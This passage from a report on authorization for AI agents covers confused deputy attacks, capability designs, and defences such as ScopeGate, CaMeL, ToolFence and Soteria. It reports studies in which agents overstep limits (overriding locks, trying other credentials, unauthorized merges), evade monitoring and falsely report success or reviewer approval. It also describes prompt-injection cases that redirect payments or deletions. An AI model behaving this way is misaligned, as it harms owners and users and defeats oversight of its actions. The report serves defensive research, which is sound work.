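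This correlation may not be causal, because the agents decided when to ask. An agent that happens to approach a task cautiously may both ask questions and stay within its limits, even if the questions make no difference. Some tasks may also have limits that are easier to notice, which would both prompt questions and prevent violations. The statistical adjustment does not compare runs of the same task with each other, so it cannot rule this out.

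The timing of the questions is another difficulty. Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these, every question came after the first violation. Excluding those 214 runs would not make the comparison fair, because an agent that oversteps in its first action has no chance to ask beforehand.

Models that ask more do not always overstep less. GLM 5.3 asked the user in 30.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, yet GLM 5.3 had the higher rate of violations. A better test would randomly choose which runs allow questions. The simulated user always replied and never reversed a decision, so a better test would also need real people, who may be away or may approve a request without reading it.

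Qu and colleagues came somewhat closer to an experiment by running the same models in different harnesses. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded the user's request in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The more permissive Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across harnesses. Because the harness caused the pause, differences in caution between models cannot explain the result.

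However, the harnesses differ in other ways, and an agent that keeps pausing may do less of everything. OpenHands had no such advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its rate was 18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two harnesses. In those tests, the model chose whether to ask. This suggests an enforced pause may matter more than the option to ask, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

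### Why the rates differ so much

The three main studies gave agents different obstacles and counted different things:

| | Jha and colleagues | Lim and Neo | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent | An error, such as a closed file | A read-only file, a rejected credential, or a user who only asks questions | The user's instruction |
| What counts | Any of 13 unsafe behaviours, including plans and attempts | The behaviour under test, including failed attempts | An unauthorized action the agent performed |
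| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20; Claude Opus 4.8 in a pilot | Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 |
| Runs | 2,000 | 900 | 6,864 |
| Main result | 64.9% | 87–94% for the read-only file, before the written rule | 19.2% |

No model appears in more than one of the studies, so the rates cannot be used to rank models across them. The gap between 19.2% and roughly 90% probably has more to do with the tasks than the models. An agent in AuthorizationBench always had a permitted way to finish. The agents facing the read-only file could deliver the feature only by overriding the lock, so respecting it meant reporting a failure. Developers largely train agents to complete tasks, which may make it hard for agents to report failure.

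Newer agents may also be more restrained, at least when the forbidden route is labeled. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested coding agents in October 2026 with their usual permission prompts switched off. In one scenario, a service refused the agent's request while an older route, marked "do not use", remained available. Other scenarios offered a destructive shortcut or contained a planted instruction. Across 90 steps in which a separate program blocked and logged forbidden requests, agents attempted only five. All five came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and all were blocked.

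Dhuri's study is small, with one run of each test. A mistake in the test script also kept Dhuri from measuring whether a page of written rules changed what agents did at these boundaries when nothing blocked them. Still, five attempts in 90 is far below the rates for unexplained locks and is consistent with the effect of Lim and Neo's written rule.

These tests put an obstacle in every session, whereas ordinary use does not. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2%, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. In some of these, agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorization or falsely stated that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At that rate, a company running 1,000 coding sessions a day would have about 20 severe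 cases of each kind daily.

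## Ambient authority and capabilities compared

Owners cannot count on an agent to respect every restriction, so the way the underlying system handles requests matters a great deal. For the compiler, Hardy proposed replacing file names and licences with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output file.

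The compiler would then write statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the customer's. Typing BILL would not work, because the compiler would no longer turn names into files, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not supply one. The compiler also would not need to "switch hats", because choosing a capability determines both which file to write and whose authority to use. Tymshare's system had one mechanism for telling the compiler which file to write and another for authorizing the write, which Hardy thought was a sign of poor design. Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes his rule as "don't separate designation from authority".

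### One deletion under two designs

Suppose Priya asks an agent to delete old-plan.txt from a shared drive. Priya may delete that file but may only read budget.txt, which is in the same folder. The agent has a service account that may delete anything on the drive. With this ambient authority, the request goes as follows:

1. Priya types "delete old-plan.txt".
2. The model produces a call to the deletion tool with the path /team/old-plan.txt.
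3. The harness attaches the service account's credentials and sends the call to the drive.
4. The drive finds the file at that path and checks whether the service account may delete it.
5. The account may, so the drive deletes the file.

The result is correct, but it did not depend on Priya's own rights. If Priya had typed "budget.txt", or text in a document had led the model to write that path, the drive would have made the same check and deleted the budget.

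In a capability design, the agent has no standing access to the drive, so Priya has to supply the right to delete the file along with the request:

1. The harness opens a file picker that runs with Priya's rights, and Priya selects old-plan.txt for deletion.
2. The picker gives the harness a capability to delete that file. It could not do this for budget.txt, which Priya may not delete.
3. The model handles only text, so the harness keeps the capability and tells the model that "file 1" is available to delete.
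4. The model calls the deletion tool with "file 1".
5. The harness uses the capability, and the drive deletes the file it refers to.

| | Ambient authority | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the call refers to | Whatever file is at a path | The file Priya selected |
| What the system checks | Whether the service account may delete that file | Whether Priya may delete it, at the time of selection |
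| Whose authority deletes the file | The service account's | Priya's, for this file only |

The paper *ACLs don't* argues that access control lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because messages between them do not retain the necessary information. Here the drive receives messages from the agent but not from Priya.

Alan Karp, who worked on access control at HP Labs, suggested a quick test for this fault. In the version he posted to a mailing list on capabilities, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (Karp, 2019), Alice calls Bob's service and tells it to use Carol's. If Bob cannot call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the system is vulnerable. The agent with the service account fails this test. Giving the agent Priya's login would protect the budget but let it do everything Priya can, which Karp called a gross violation of the principle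 that programs should have no more authority than they need.

*String processing errors* (Karp, 2026) relays the example of a system that grants access to everything in the folder /data. The path /data/../etc/passwd starts with the right folder, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so the operating system opens a password file outside it. A capability for a particular file avoids this problem because nothing looks up a path after the check.

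The picker doesn't have to ask Priya extra questions. Karp credits Marc Stiegler with the insight that people already point at whatever they want to work on, so the system can treat pointing as permission. Double-clicking a presentation, for example, can give the presentation program the right to edit that file. A typed request is harder because something has to match the name "old-plan.txt" to a file. If a search running with the agent's broad rights does the matching, the original problem returns.

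### Why access lists and capabilities are not equivalent

Many computer scientists considered the two designs interchangeable because they pictured both as ways to store the same table of permissions, with a row for each principal and a column for each object. An access control list stores one column with its object, and a capability list stores one row with its principal.

Miller and colleagues objected that the table is a snapshot that leaves out how programs refer to objects and how entries change. An access list points from a file to the principals who may use it, so a program needs a separate way to name the file. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can serve as the file's name.

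This difference makes possible what they call *no designation without authority*: designating an object always conveys the authority to use it. Access-list systems can't have this property because they keep names and permissions in different places. A related property, *no ambient authority*, requires a program to select the authority it uses for each access. Any system with the first property also has the second, because every request must designate something and so selects the authority that the designation carries.

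A system can also separate names from authority without having ambient authority. Miller and colleagues compared this to a world of locked doors, where anyone can point to a door but only someone with the key can open it. The compiler could keep one key labelled "billing" and accept another from the customer for debugging output. It would be safe if it used each key only for its own purpose, but not if it tried every key until one opened the door. An agent makes the same mistake when it is refused and then tries whatever credentials it can find, as the PocketOS agent did with a token meant for web domains.

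In practice, access lists usually assign permissions to accounts, so two runs of an agent under one account share the same permissions. Capability systems let programs create new subjects, each with its own authority, so an orchestrator can start a sub-agent that has access to only one file. The orchestrator can pass a capability only to a program it already has access to, which limits where authority can spread.

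The remaining property is that capabilities can refer to programs as well as data, which lets the owner withdraw access. Instead of a direct capability for a file, Priya could give the agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that relays requests to the file, and keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. Turning it off would also cut off any sub-agent that had received the capability from the agent. Doing so during a task carries the same risk as ending any other grant early.

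Miller and colleagues claimed that when designation and authority are inseparable, an attacker cannot designate an object they have no right to use. Because no security model can prevent bad programs, they did not claim that capabilities make deputies infallible.

### A formal comparison

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally tested how far this protection extends. They defined a small programming language in which every storage location r has an owner O(r). Principals have ranks, and code running as principal ρ may write to r only if ρ ranks at least as high as the owner (ρ ≥ O(r)). A write capability W_r and a read capability R_r are separate values.

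They gave the language two *semantics*, or sets of rules for running a program, which apply this policy at different moments:

- Under access control, code may hold any W_r, and the system checks ρ ≥ O(r) when the code writes.
- Under capabilities, the system checks every value that the code computes or reads, and stops the program if the value is a W_r for which ρ ≥ O(r) is false. Code therefore never obtains a write capability it may not use.

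Their first theorem is that any step the capability rules allow, the access control rules allow too. The reverse is false. Consider the one-line program

W_r₁ := W_r₂

which stores a capability for r₂ in location r₁, and suppose ρ may write to r₁ but not to r₂. Access control lets the program finish, since it writes only to r₁. The capability rules stop it, because ρ would have to hold W_r₂. Access control is thus strictly more permissive, but only in the sense that more programs can run. Rajani and colleagues also proved that neither set of rules ever lets code write to a location its principal may not write to.

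The capability rules in the study are stricter than those of many real systems, where references are unforgeable and whoever obtains one may use it. Rajani and colleagues pointed out that under these looser rules, a bug could leak a capability nobody meant to grant, and its use would still count as authorized. Their rules avoid this by comparing every value with an explicit policy, which they acknowledged adds a lot of overhead. Hardy, by contrast, reported excellent performance from KeyKOS, a capability operating system that relied on possession alone. His team had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but the team's systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists.

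### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

To define a confused deputy attack, Rajani and colleagues took a program E with a gap where the attacker can insert any code, and a set of locations the attacker wants to change. The program is free from such attacks if, for every code c that the attacker inserts and every location r in the set, at least one of these conditions holds when the program finishes:

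1. *No control.* The final value of r would have been the same whatever code the attacker had inserted.
2. *Direct write.* Some code running with the attacker's authority alone could have given r that value.

An attack occurs when the attacker influences a location r through the deputy in a way that would otherwise be impossible. There is no attack if the attacker has no control over r, or if the attacker could have written the value directly.

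The compiler's output file fails both conditions under access control, because the customer can name BILL as the destination and change what the compiler writes there. Under the capability rules, the customer would have to give the compiler a capability for BILL, which the customer cannot obtain.

A different one-line deputy defeats the capability rules:

W_r := !R_s

The exclamation mark means "read the contents of", so this program copies the contents of location s into location r. Suppose the attacker may write to s but not to r. If the attacker puts 41 or 42 in s, the same number ends up in r. The attacker controls r and could not have written to it directly, so both conditions fail. Yet the attacker never supplied a capability. The deputy already held W_r, and the attacker influenced only the value the deputy wrote. Rajani and colleagues compared this to an SQL injection attack, in which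 a visitor's text reaches a protected database through a web server.

The attacker may not need to supply even the value. In another of their examples, the deputy reads a yes-or-no value from location a and then writes one of two fixed numbers to h:

if !R_a then W_h := 41 else W_h := 42

An attacker who can write to `a` but not to `h` decides which number ends up in `h`. Such cases are called *implicit designation*, because the deputy already has the capability it uses. In *explicit designation*, as with the compiler's output file, the attacker supplies the capability.

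Whether this contradicts Miller and colleagues depends on what counts as a confused deputy. *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026) describes it as a program that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. Only the programmer chose r in the copying program, so by that description the deputy is not confused. The two results are then compatible. Capabilities prevent attackers from naming objects they have no right to, but not from influencing what a deputy does with the objects it can already reach. For the owner of an agent, the second problem is at least as serious.

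Rajani and colleagues proved that the capability rules prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the stored data contains a capability for a location the attacker wants to change but may not write to. They called this condition extremely strong. A deputy that meets it can change nothing of interest that its client couldn't change itself, which removes most of the reasons for having a deputy.

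The definition must also allow legitimate influence. For example, a customer affects the bill by submitting a longer program, and the compiler is supposed to permit this. The programmer can therefore mark code that deliberately acts on someone else's input as *endorsed*. The definition excludes endorsed code, so it cannot detect mistakes there.

### Tracking where values come from

Since the trouble lies in what influences a write, Rajani and colleagues turned to *provenance tracking*, in which the system records where each value came from. It labels a value with a principal who ranks no higher than any principal whose data went into it. Before a write to r, the system checks the rank of the code as before, and also requires

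ℓ ≥ O(r)

where ℓ is the lowest label among everything that determined the location and the value. In the copying program, the value from s carries the attacker's low label, so the system refuses to write it to r.

A simple version of tracking follows values as the program copies them. A fuller version also lowers the label of everything the program does after a choice that depended on low-ranking data, until that branch of the program ends. The table compares both with the earlier rules:

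| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copies | Tracking copies and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the output file | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Deputy copies the attacker's value | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker's value decides which number the deputy writes | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Stopped |
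| Low-ranking data decides the number, with no attacker present | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |

The fuller version prevents every attack outside endorsed code, with no conditions on the program. Its drawback is that it also stops a harmless program, as the last row shows.

This problem is severe for a language model because any part of its input may affect any call it produces, and the system can't see a branch end where it could restore the higher label. A cautious tracker would have to give every call the lowest label of anything the model has read. After reading one email from a stranger, the agent could change only what the stranger could change. Tracking is more practical when some values bypass the model, such as when the harness takes the file to delete directly from Priya's selection.

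### How to write a deputy

On the mailing list, Karp asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that one is easy to build. A deputy can put its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one by its label. If the deputy uses only capabilities that the client supplies, the client must already have the authority.

Mark Miller, first author of *Capability Myths Demolished*, agreed that a deputy is safe if it accepts only capabilities as designations, but said this restriction is so severe that many normal deputies would break it. His looser rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably safe if it avoids *rights amplification*, which means combining two things to gain authority that neither provides alone.

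A common form of rights amplification uses a sealed box, which holds a capability that only someone with the matching "unsealer" can take out. A person can therefore carry a capability without being able to use it. In the 2019 discussion, Lemmer-Webber warned against a deputy that keeps a "bucket of unsealers" and tries each one on any box it receives. A client could then hand over a box the client cannot open and have the deputy use what is inside. Kevin Reid answered that the deputy must remember what each unsealer is for and use it only for that purpose.

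Lemmer-Webber also described an imaginary program called StudlyBot, which rewrites blog posts in irregular capitals, posts the result as a comment and emails a copy to whoever requested it. A blogger gives it access to read and comment on every post. A reader without access to a private post then asks StudlyBot to rewrite it and receives the text by email. The formal definition does not cover this leak, because it includes only what an attacker can change, not what an attacker can learn. Like StudlyBot, many agents have broad read access and tend to send results to whoever asked.

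Names can cause confusion even when every capability is valid. *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) gives an example in which Bob receives permission to query a resource from Alice and permission to update it from Carol. Bob calls a service that queries its first argument and updates its second, and gives the resource's name for both. The system has no way to determine which permission belongs to which argument, and if it matches them incorrectly, the call fails even though Bob supplied everything it needed. Karp conceded that this is a corner case that took months to find. Matt Rice objected more broadly that bundling permissions leads the receiving program to choose among them, when the requesting program should choose.

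A language model agent resembles Leslie's deputy with a table. The model cannot hold a capability, so it writes a label such as "file 1" and the harness looks that label up in a table. Labels are safer than paths because they can refer only to what the harness has put in the table. But anyone whose text influences the model may also influence which label it writes.

### Blind writes through a valid capability

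For Maria Lopez's duplicate account, a capability would replace the account number. The manager would select the account on a screen, and the agent would receive the right to delete only that account. After that, a mistyped digit, an outdated memory or a false ticket could not redirect the deletion.

The agent still cannot tell whether the manager selected the right account. The capability lets it delete the account but not read it, so the deletion remains a blind write, and its error rate is now the rate at which people select the wrong account. Such a mistake would not meet the formal definition of a confused deputy attack, because there is no attacker.

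Capability systems allow blind writes by design, so a program can overwrite data it cannot read. In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert argued that these systems could not enforce the Bell-LaPadula rule against leaking information to lower security levels. Miller and colleagues answered with a design in which a program at a low security level holds a capability to write to a high-level memory segment but none to read it.

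Capabilities can help when intersecting the user's and agent's permissions leaves the agent unable to check its target. In the contract example, the user could read the contract and the agent could read a register of expiry dates, but the intersection kept neither permission. In a capability design, the user can pass the agent capabilities to read and write the contract, and the agent can keep its own capability to read the register. The agent can then check both the contract and the register before using the user's capability to replace the contract. It must still avoid revealing the register's other contents to the user, which StudlyBot's design would fail to do.

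None of this works if the agent also has another route to the same objects. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the disadvantages of both than they gained. For example, limiting a coding agent to a capability for one file is almost pointless if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

### Choosing between two valid capabilities

Suppose Priya selects plan-a.txt and plan-b.txt and asks the agent to compare them and delete the outdated one. Priya is allowed to delete both files, so the agent receives a capability for each. A contractor who can edit plan-b.txt but can't delete plan-a.txt has added the line "This version replaces plan A" to plan-b.txt. The agent relies on this line and deletes plan-a.txt, which was the current plan.

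Every capability was valid and came from Priya, and both files were the ones Priya selected. In the notation of Rajani and colleagues, the agent's decision amounts to

if !R_b then W_a := deleted else W_b := deleted

where R_b reads the contractor's text. The contractor had no right to delete plan-a but caused its deletion, so this is a confused deputy attack by implicit designation. As with the false ticket about account 48213, a filter for injected commands might miss it. Comparing the dates on which somebody last changed each file would not be safe either, since the contractor's edit makes plan-b look newer.

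The harness could instead give the agent capabilities to read both plans, but withhold the capability to delete until Priya has seen the agent's choice and selected the file. The contractor's text could still mislead Priya, but misleading the model alone would no longer be enough to delete anything. Karp (2026), in *Certificate capabilities*, has long insisted on a similar rule, that the holder of a certificate for several files should first derive a narrower one for the single file it wants to use. Karp admitted having trouble justifying this rule. The two plans suggest a reason for it, but the rule helps here only if Priya does the narrowing, since the model would narrow the certificate to the wrong file.

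Capabilities an agent doesn't need are a risk even when the task involves no choice. Databricks describes an agent that can read a table and grant others access to it. During a job that requires only reading, hidden text could lead the agent to share the table. Without the capability to grant access, the agent could not share it, even if the text misled it.

A capability also doesn't control what the agent writes. Slides from a UT Austin course note that when software posts students' grades, the operating system "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". An agent grading an essay with a capability for only that student's record couldn't change another student's grade, but the words "this deserves full marks" in the essay might still lead it to give that student a higher grade.

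The narrowest grants suit tasks where the user can name the objects in advance. If Priya asks the agent to delete whatever is stale in a folder of 3,000 files, the agent has to choose the files. Priya can give it capabilities to delete all 3,000 and accept that text in any of them may sway its choices. Alternatively, Priya can let the agent read the files and propose a list, then grant it capabilities to delete only the files on that list. This protects the files Priya wants to keep only if Priya reads the list carefully.

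## Authorization systems built for agents

Per-call authorization checks each tool call, with its actual arguments, before it takes effect. If an agent wants to delete 3,000 files and the list is too long for a person to check, software can check each deletion as the agent requests it. Some recent systems for agents do this, while others limit which tools are shown to the model or which text can influence its plans.

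These systems guard against different faults. The request may come from someone with no right to make it (a wrong requester), the call may name an object the requester did not mean (a wrong target), or the object may be one that nobody has looked at (a missing observation), as in a blind write.

### What common frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that connects a model to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, none of them has code that checks the specific values in a tool call and blocks the call if the check fails.

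LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all let the developer choose which tools the model may use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", a looser use of "capability" than Hardy's. LangChain looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Errors are most serious in Stripe's toolkit because it handles payments. A developer can limit it to certain actions and give it a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Format checks do not catch an attacker's account number, because it has the same format as any other.

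To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system, and the change went through. The audit covers default behavior, and developers can add their own checks, including human approval. Stripe's remote service may also have checks that are not visible in the public code.

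How much this matters depends on how often models produce such calls. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Companies have a reason to use cheaper models for high-volume work, so the more easily misled models may handle the most requests. However, one researcher measured this gap in single-turn scenarios and gave no confidence interval for it, and some models in both groups had high rates. Wording also made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the planted text was crude and 45.9% when it fitted the task.

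### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that checks each call between the model and the tools. It contains no language model and applies five rules in order:

1. *Scope.* The policy must list the tool.
2. *Authorization.* Each restricted argument must have a value from a list of allowed values.
3. *Money ceiling.* A payment must be a finite number between zero and a fixed limit.
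4. *Idempotency.* Where the policy requires it, trusted code must supply a key that limits repeats of the same action.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

The payout change fails the second check because the list contains only the merchant's own account. The operator has to write this list without using any model output, even indirectly, since text that can corrupt a call might otherwise corrupt the list too.

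ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls in a set of evasions that used tricks such as lookalike characters and misspelled tool names. The set had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" (NaN) as an amount because the check against the limit did not catch that value. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized calls. It also accepted all 10 legitimate calls in a test of false refusals, but with so few calls, the actual rate of false refusals could be as high as about 30%.

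A list of allowed values suits payout accounts, since a merchant has only a few. It would not protect Maria Lopez's account, because a support agent may need to delete any customer's account. The list would have to include all of them, so a call that named the wrong account would pass. The rules also do not depend on who made the request, unless the operator loads a different policy for each user.

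Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the idempotency rule can also fail when an agent responds to a timeout by changing its plan. If the agent splits an order in two or switches tools, the new attempt may not share an identifier with the old one, so the service won't recognize it as a repeat.

### Hiding tools from the model

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) describes a simpler approach that uses a proxy for the Model Context Protocol. Each tool has a label such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent presents a signed token that states its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those its role permits. The proxy checks the role again when the agent calls a tool, so the agent cannot use a forbidden tool even if the model guesses its name or copies it from hostile text.

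Uppala tested three models on 200 tasks in which the agent was not permitted to use the most relevant tool. In one task, a message to an analytics agent claimed to come from the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible | All visible, with written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
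|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The rates of zero follow from the design. The other rates may be higher than in ordinary use because the test required the model to call a tool. Stronger models might do better.

Another test gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy and allowed them to decline. Behind the proxy, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases and Qwen in 86%, but Llama in 29%. In the rest, Llama called a permitted tool anyway. Hiding a tool prevents a model from using it, but the model may then call an unsuitable one instead.

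This could make blind writes worse. If an agent's role covers deletion but not lookup, the proxy shows it the deletion tool and hides the lookup tool. The proxy also does not check which record a call names. It checks the agent's role but not the user's, so an employee could still get everyone's salaries from an agent with access to the HR database.

### CaMeL and its successors

With ScopeGate or the proxy, the same model still reads untrusted text and decides what to do. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates these two jobs. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text and extracts values for the program, but it cannot call tools or send instructions to the privileged model.

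The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are closer to the provenance labels of Rajani and colleagues than to Hardy's unforgeable references.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete the duplicate account named in the latest support ticket. The program might be:

```
ticket = get_latest_ticket()
number = quarantined_model("Which account is the duplicate?", ticket)
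delete_account(number)
```

If the ticket also contains an instruction to export the customer database, nothing happens, because text in the ticket cannot add a line to the program. But a false ticket can still set `number` to 48213, and the program will then delete the wrong account. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), separating the models likewise protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data those actions use.

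The tags can close this gap. `number` carries a tag showing that it came from the ticket, so a policy could make the deletion tool accept only numbers from the manager or the customer database. Somebody has to write that policy, and it would also block deletions based on legitimate tickets.

Separating the models also makes provenance tracking more practical. Because the planner does not read a stranger's email, the system marks only the values extracted from it as untrusted, not every later call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this approach. Its theorem implies that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value the system labels as trusted.

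Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. No attack succeeded, but with the Qwen3-max model the agent completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks. In a timed subset, tasks took 81.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 without a defence. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, and they used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the loss of completed tasks should shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. But even with better models, if a user asks the agent to carry out whatever steps an email lists, the planner cannot write the program without trusting the email.

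Several later systems extend CaMeL or pursue the same aim differently. Zhou and Zhang describe Fides, which tracks labels throughout the usual loop of model calls and tool results. They also describe multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events, and software can check a plan against them before it runs. *PACE* (2026) instead addresses the risk that attackers may have written the tool descriptions the planner reads.

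None of these systems supplies information the agent is missing. A CaMeL program could look up an account and compare its owner's name with the manager's request before deleting the account, but not if the agent's credentials don't permit the lookup.

### Restricting where an argument comes from

ToolFence keeps the usual agent loop and restricts the arguments of each tool call. Before the task starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions, and lists what the task permits. Each entry names a tool, its effect, how many times the agent may use it, and the permitted source of each argument. Some arguments must match an exact value from the request or a trusted record, while others must come from a particular field in another tool's output. The agent may choose unimportant arguments freely.

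For a request to pay $100 to BillPay, the entry is roughly:

send_money(recipient = BillPay, amount = 100), uses = 1

Ordinary code checks each call against the list. It rejects a payment of $100 to Mallory, although the tool and amount are right. It also rejects a second payment to BillPay, because the list allows only one. If the task needs a step that is not on the list, another model reviews the proposed call and can add an entry.

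On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero. Li and colleagues also removed its parts one at a time in tests with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark. Removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to add entries to the initial lists barely changed that rate, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed by an agent with no defence. The initial lists had evidently left out steps that the tasks needed.

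In a further test, five of 285 unauthorized calls passed all the checks. All five came from a single task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". The check correctly confirmed that the account number came from the user. A manager who typed 48213 by mistake would get the same result, and only someone who looked at the account could catch the error.

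ToolFence was weakest against attacks that spread their instructions over several records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. Li and colleagues blame this partly on the reviewing model, which sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

### A certificate for one record

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate. For the request "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate", the certificate allows only the deletion of rec-123. It also requires a preflight, in which the service works out what the deletion would affect before carrying it out. If the agent asks to delete rec-124, the system refuses. It also refuses if the agent changes the target after the preflight, because the preflight result applies only to the exact call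 it checked.

A request to find duplicates and delete the one the user approves needs two certificates. The first allows the agent to search and show what it found. The second allows deletion, and the system issues it only after the user has chosen a record. Priya's folder of stale files could work the same way. An agent without read access cannot search, so somebody else would have to find the duplicates.

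The system checks standing permissions before it applies a certificate, so a certificate cannot allow anything those permissions forbid. Whether the system keeps the agent within the user's request depends on the certificate's accuracy. When Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write certificates, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the right limits on records in only 18% to 58%.

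In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, the full system carried out no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which would still need approval. In 24 of these, the certificate had missing or weak limits. The system completed none of 108 legitimate tasks without review. It turned 36 into drafts, while 67 failed because the model produced a malformed call. Zhu and Wang calculated that stricter handling of certificates would have eliminated the unsafe drafts but left only 15 legitimate ones. Stronger models might do much better, since many failures were formatting mistakes.

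The certificate does not verify that the user chose the right record. If rec-123 is not a duplicate, the certificate still authorizes the agent to delete it, though no other record. Someone who reads the preflight result could catch the mistake, provided the result shows enough about the record.

### Requiring a read before a write

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, made observation itself a condition of acting. Their system, Soteria, enforces rules about the order of an agent's calls. The rule for deleting email is

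∀c: delete_email. ∃c′: read_email. c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c)

One rule lets an agent delete an email only if it has already read that email. A monitor enforces such rules by keeping a record of the agent's calls. When the model proposes a new call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the record and checks the record against the rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the model.

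Another rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor cannot enforce this when the agent writes, because the read has not happened yet. Soteria therefore has the agent write a plan before it starts, and software checks that every successful path through the plan includes that read. The monitor checks again at the end of the task.

Agents often skip these steps if nothing enforces them. In one test without Soteria, Gemini 3 Flash had to save the best result from a set of experiments. It listed the experiments and wrote the output file without checking whether the file already existed. It broke at least one rule in 21 of the benchmark's 43 tasks.

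An agent that can delete emails but cannot read them can never satisfy the email rule, so the monitor blocks every deletion. The block does not depend on the model's judgement, so it holds even if the model fails to notice that its permissions are inconsistent or mistakes the missing read access for a fault.

The email rule, however, requires a call to the reading tool without requiring that the call succeed. If the tool returns "permission denied" as an ordinary result, the monitor could count the refused read as a read. Soteria's rule for cancelling flights avoids this problem because it requires an earlier check to have returned "true" when testing that the customer has not yet flown. A read rule should likewise require a successful result. Soteria's rule for writing files is even looser than the email rule. It accepts an earlier listing of any directory in place of reading the file, so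 an agent that can list folders but not open files could overwrite a file without having read it.

A read rule should cover overwriting and deleting files but not adding new ones, so that drop boxes still work. It should also accept confirmation from a trusted helper.

A model can read an object and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A read rule would have made the PocketOS agent look up the storage volume before deleting it, but the agent might still have misjudged the result. Under a stronger rule, the monitor could check the result itself and allow the deletion only if no environment except staging used the volume.

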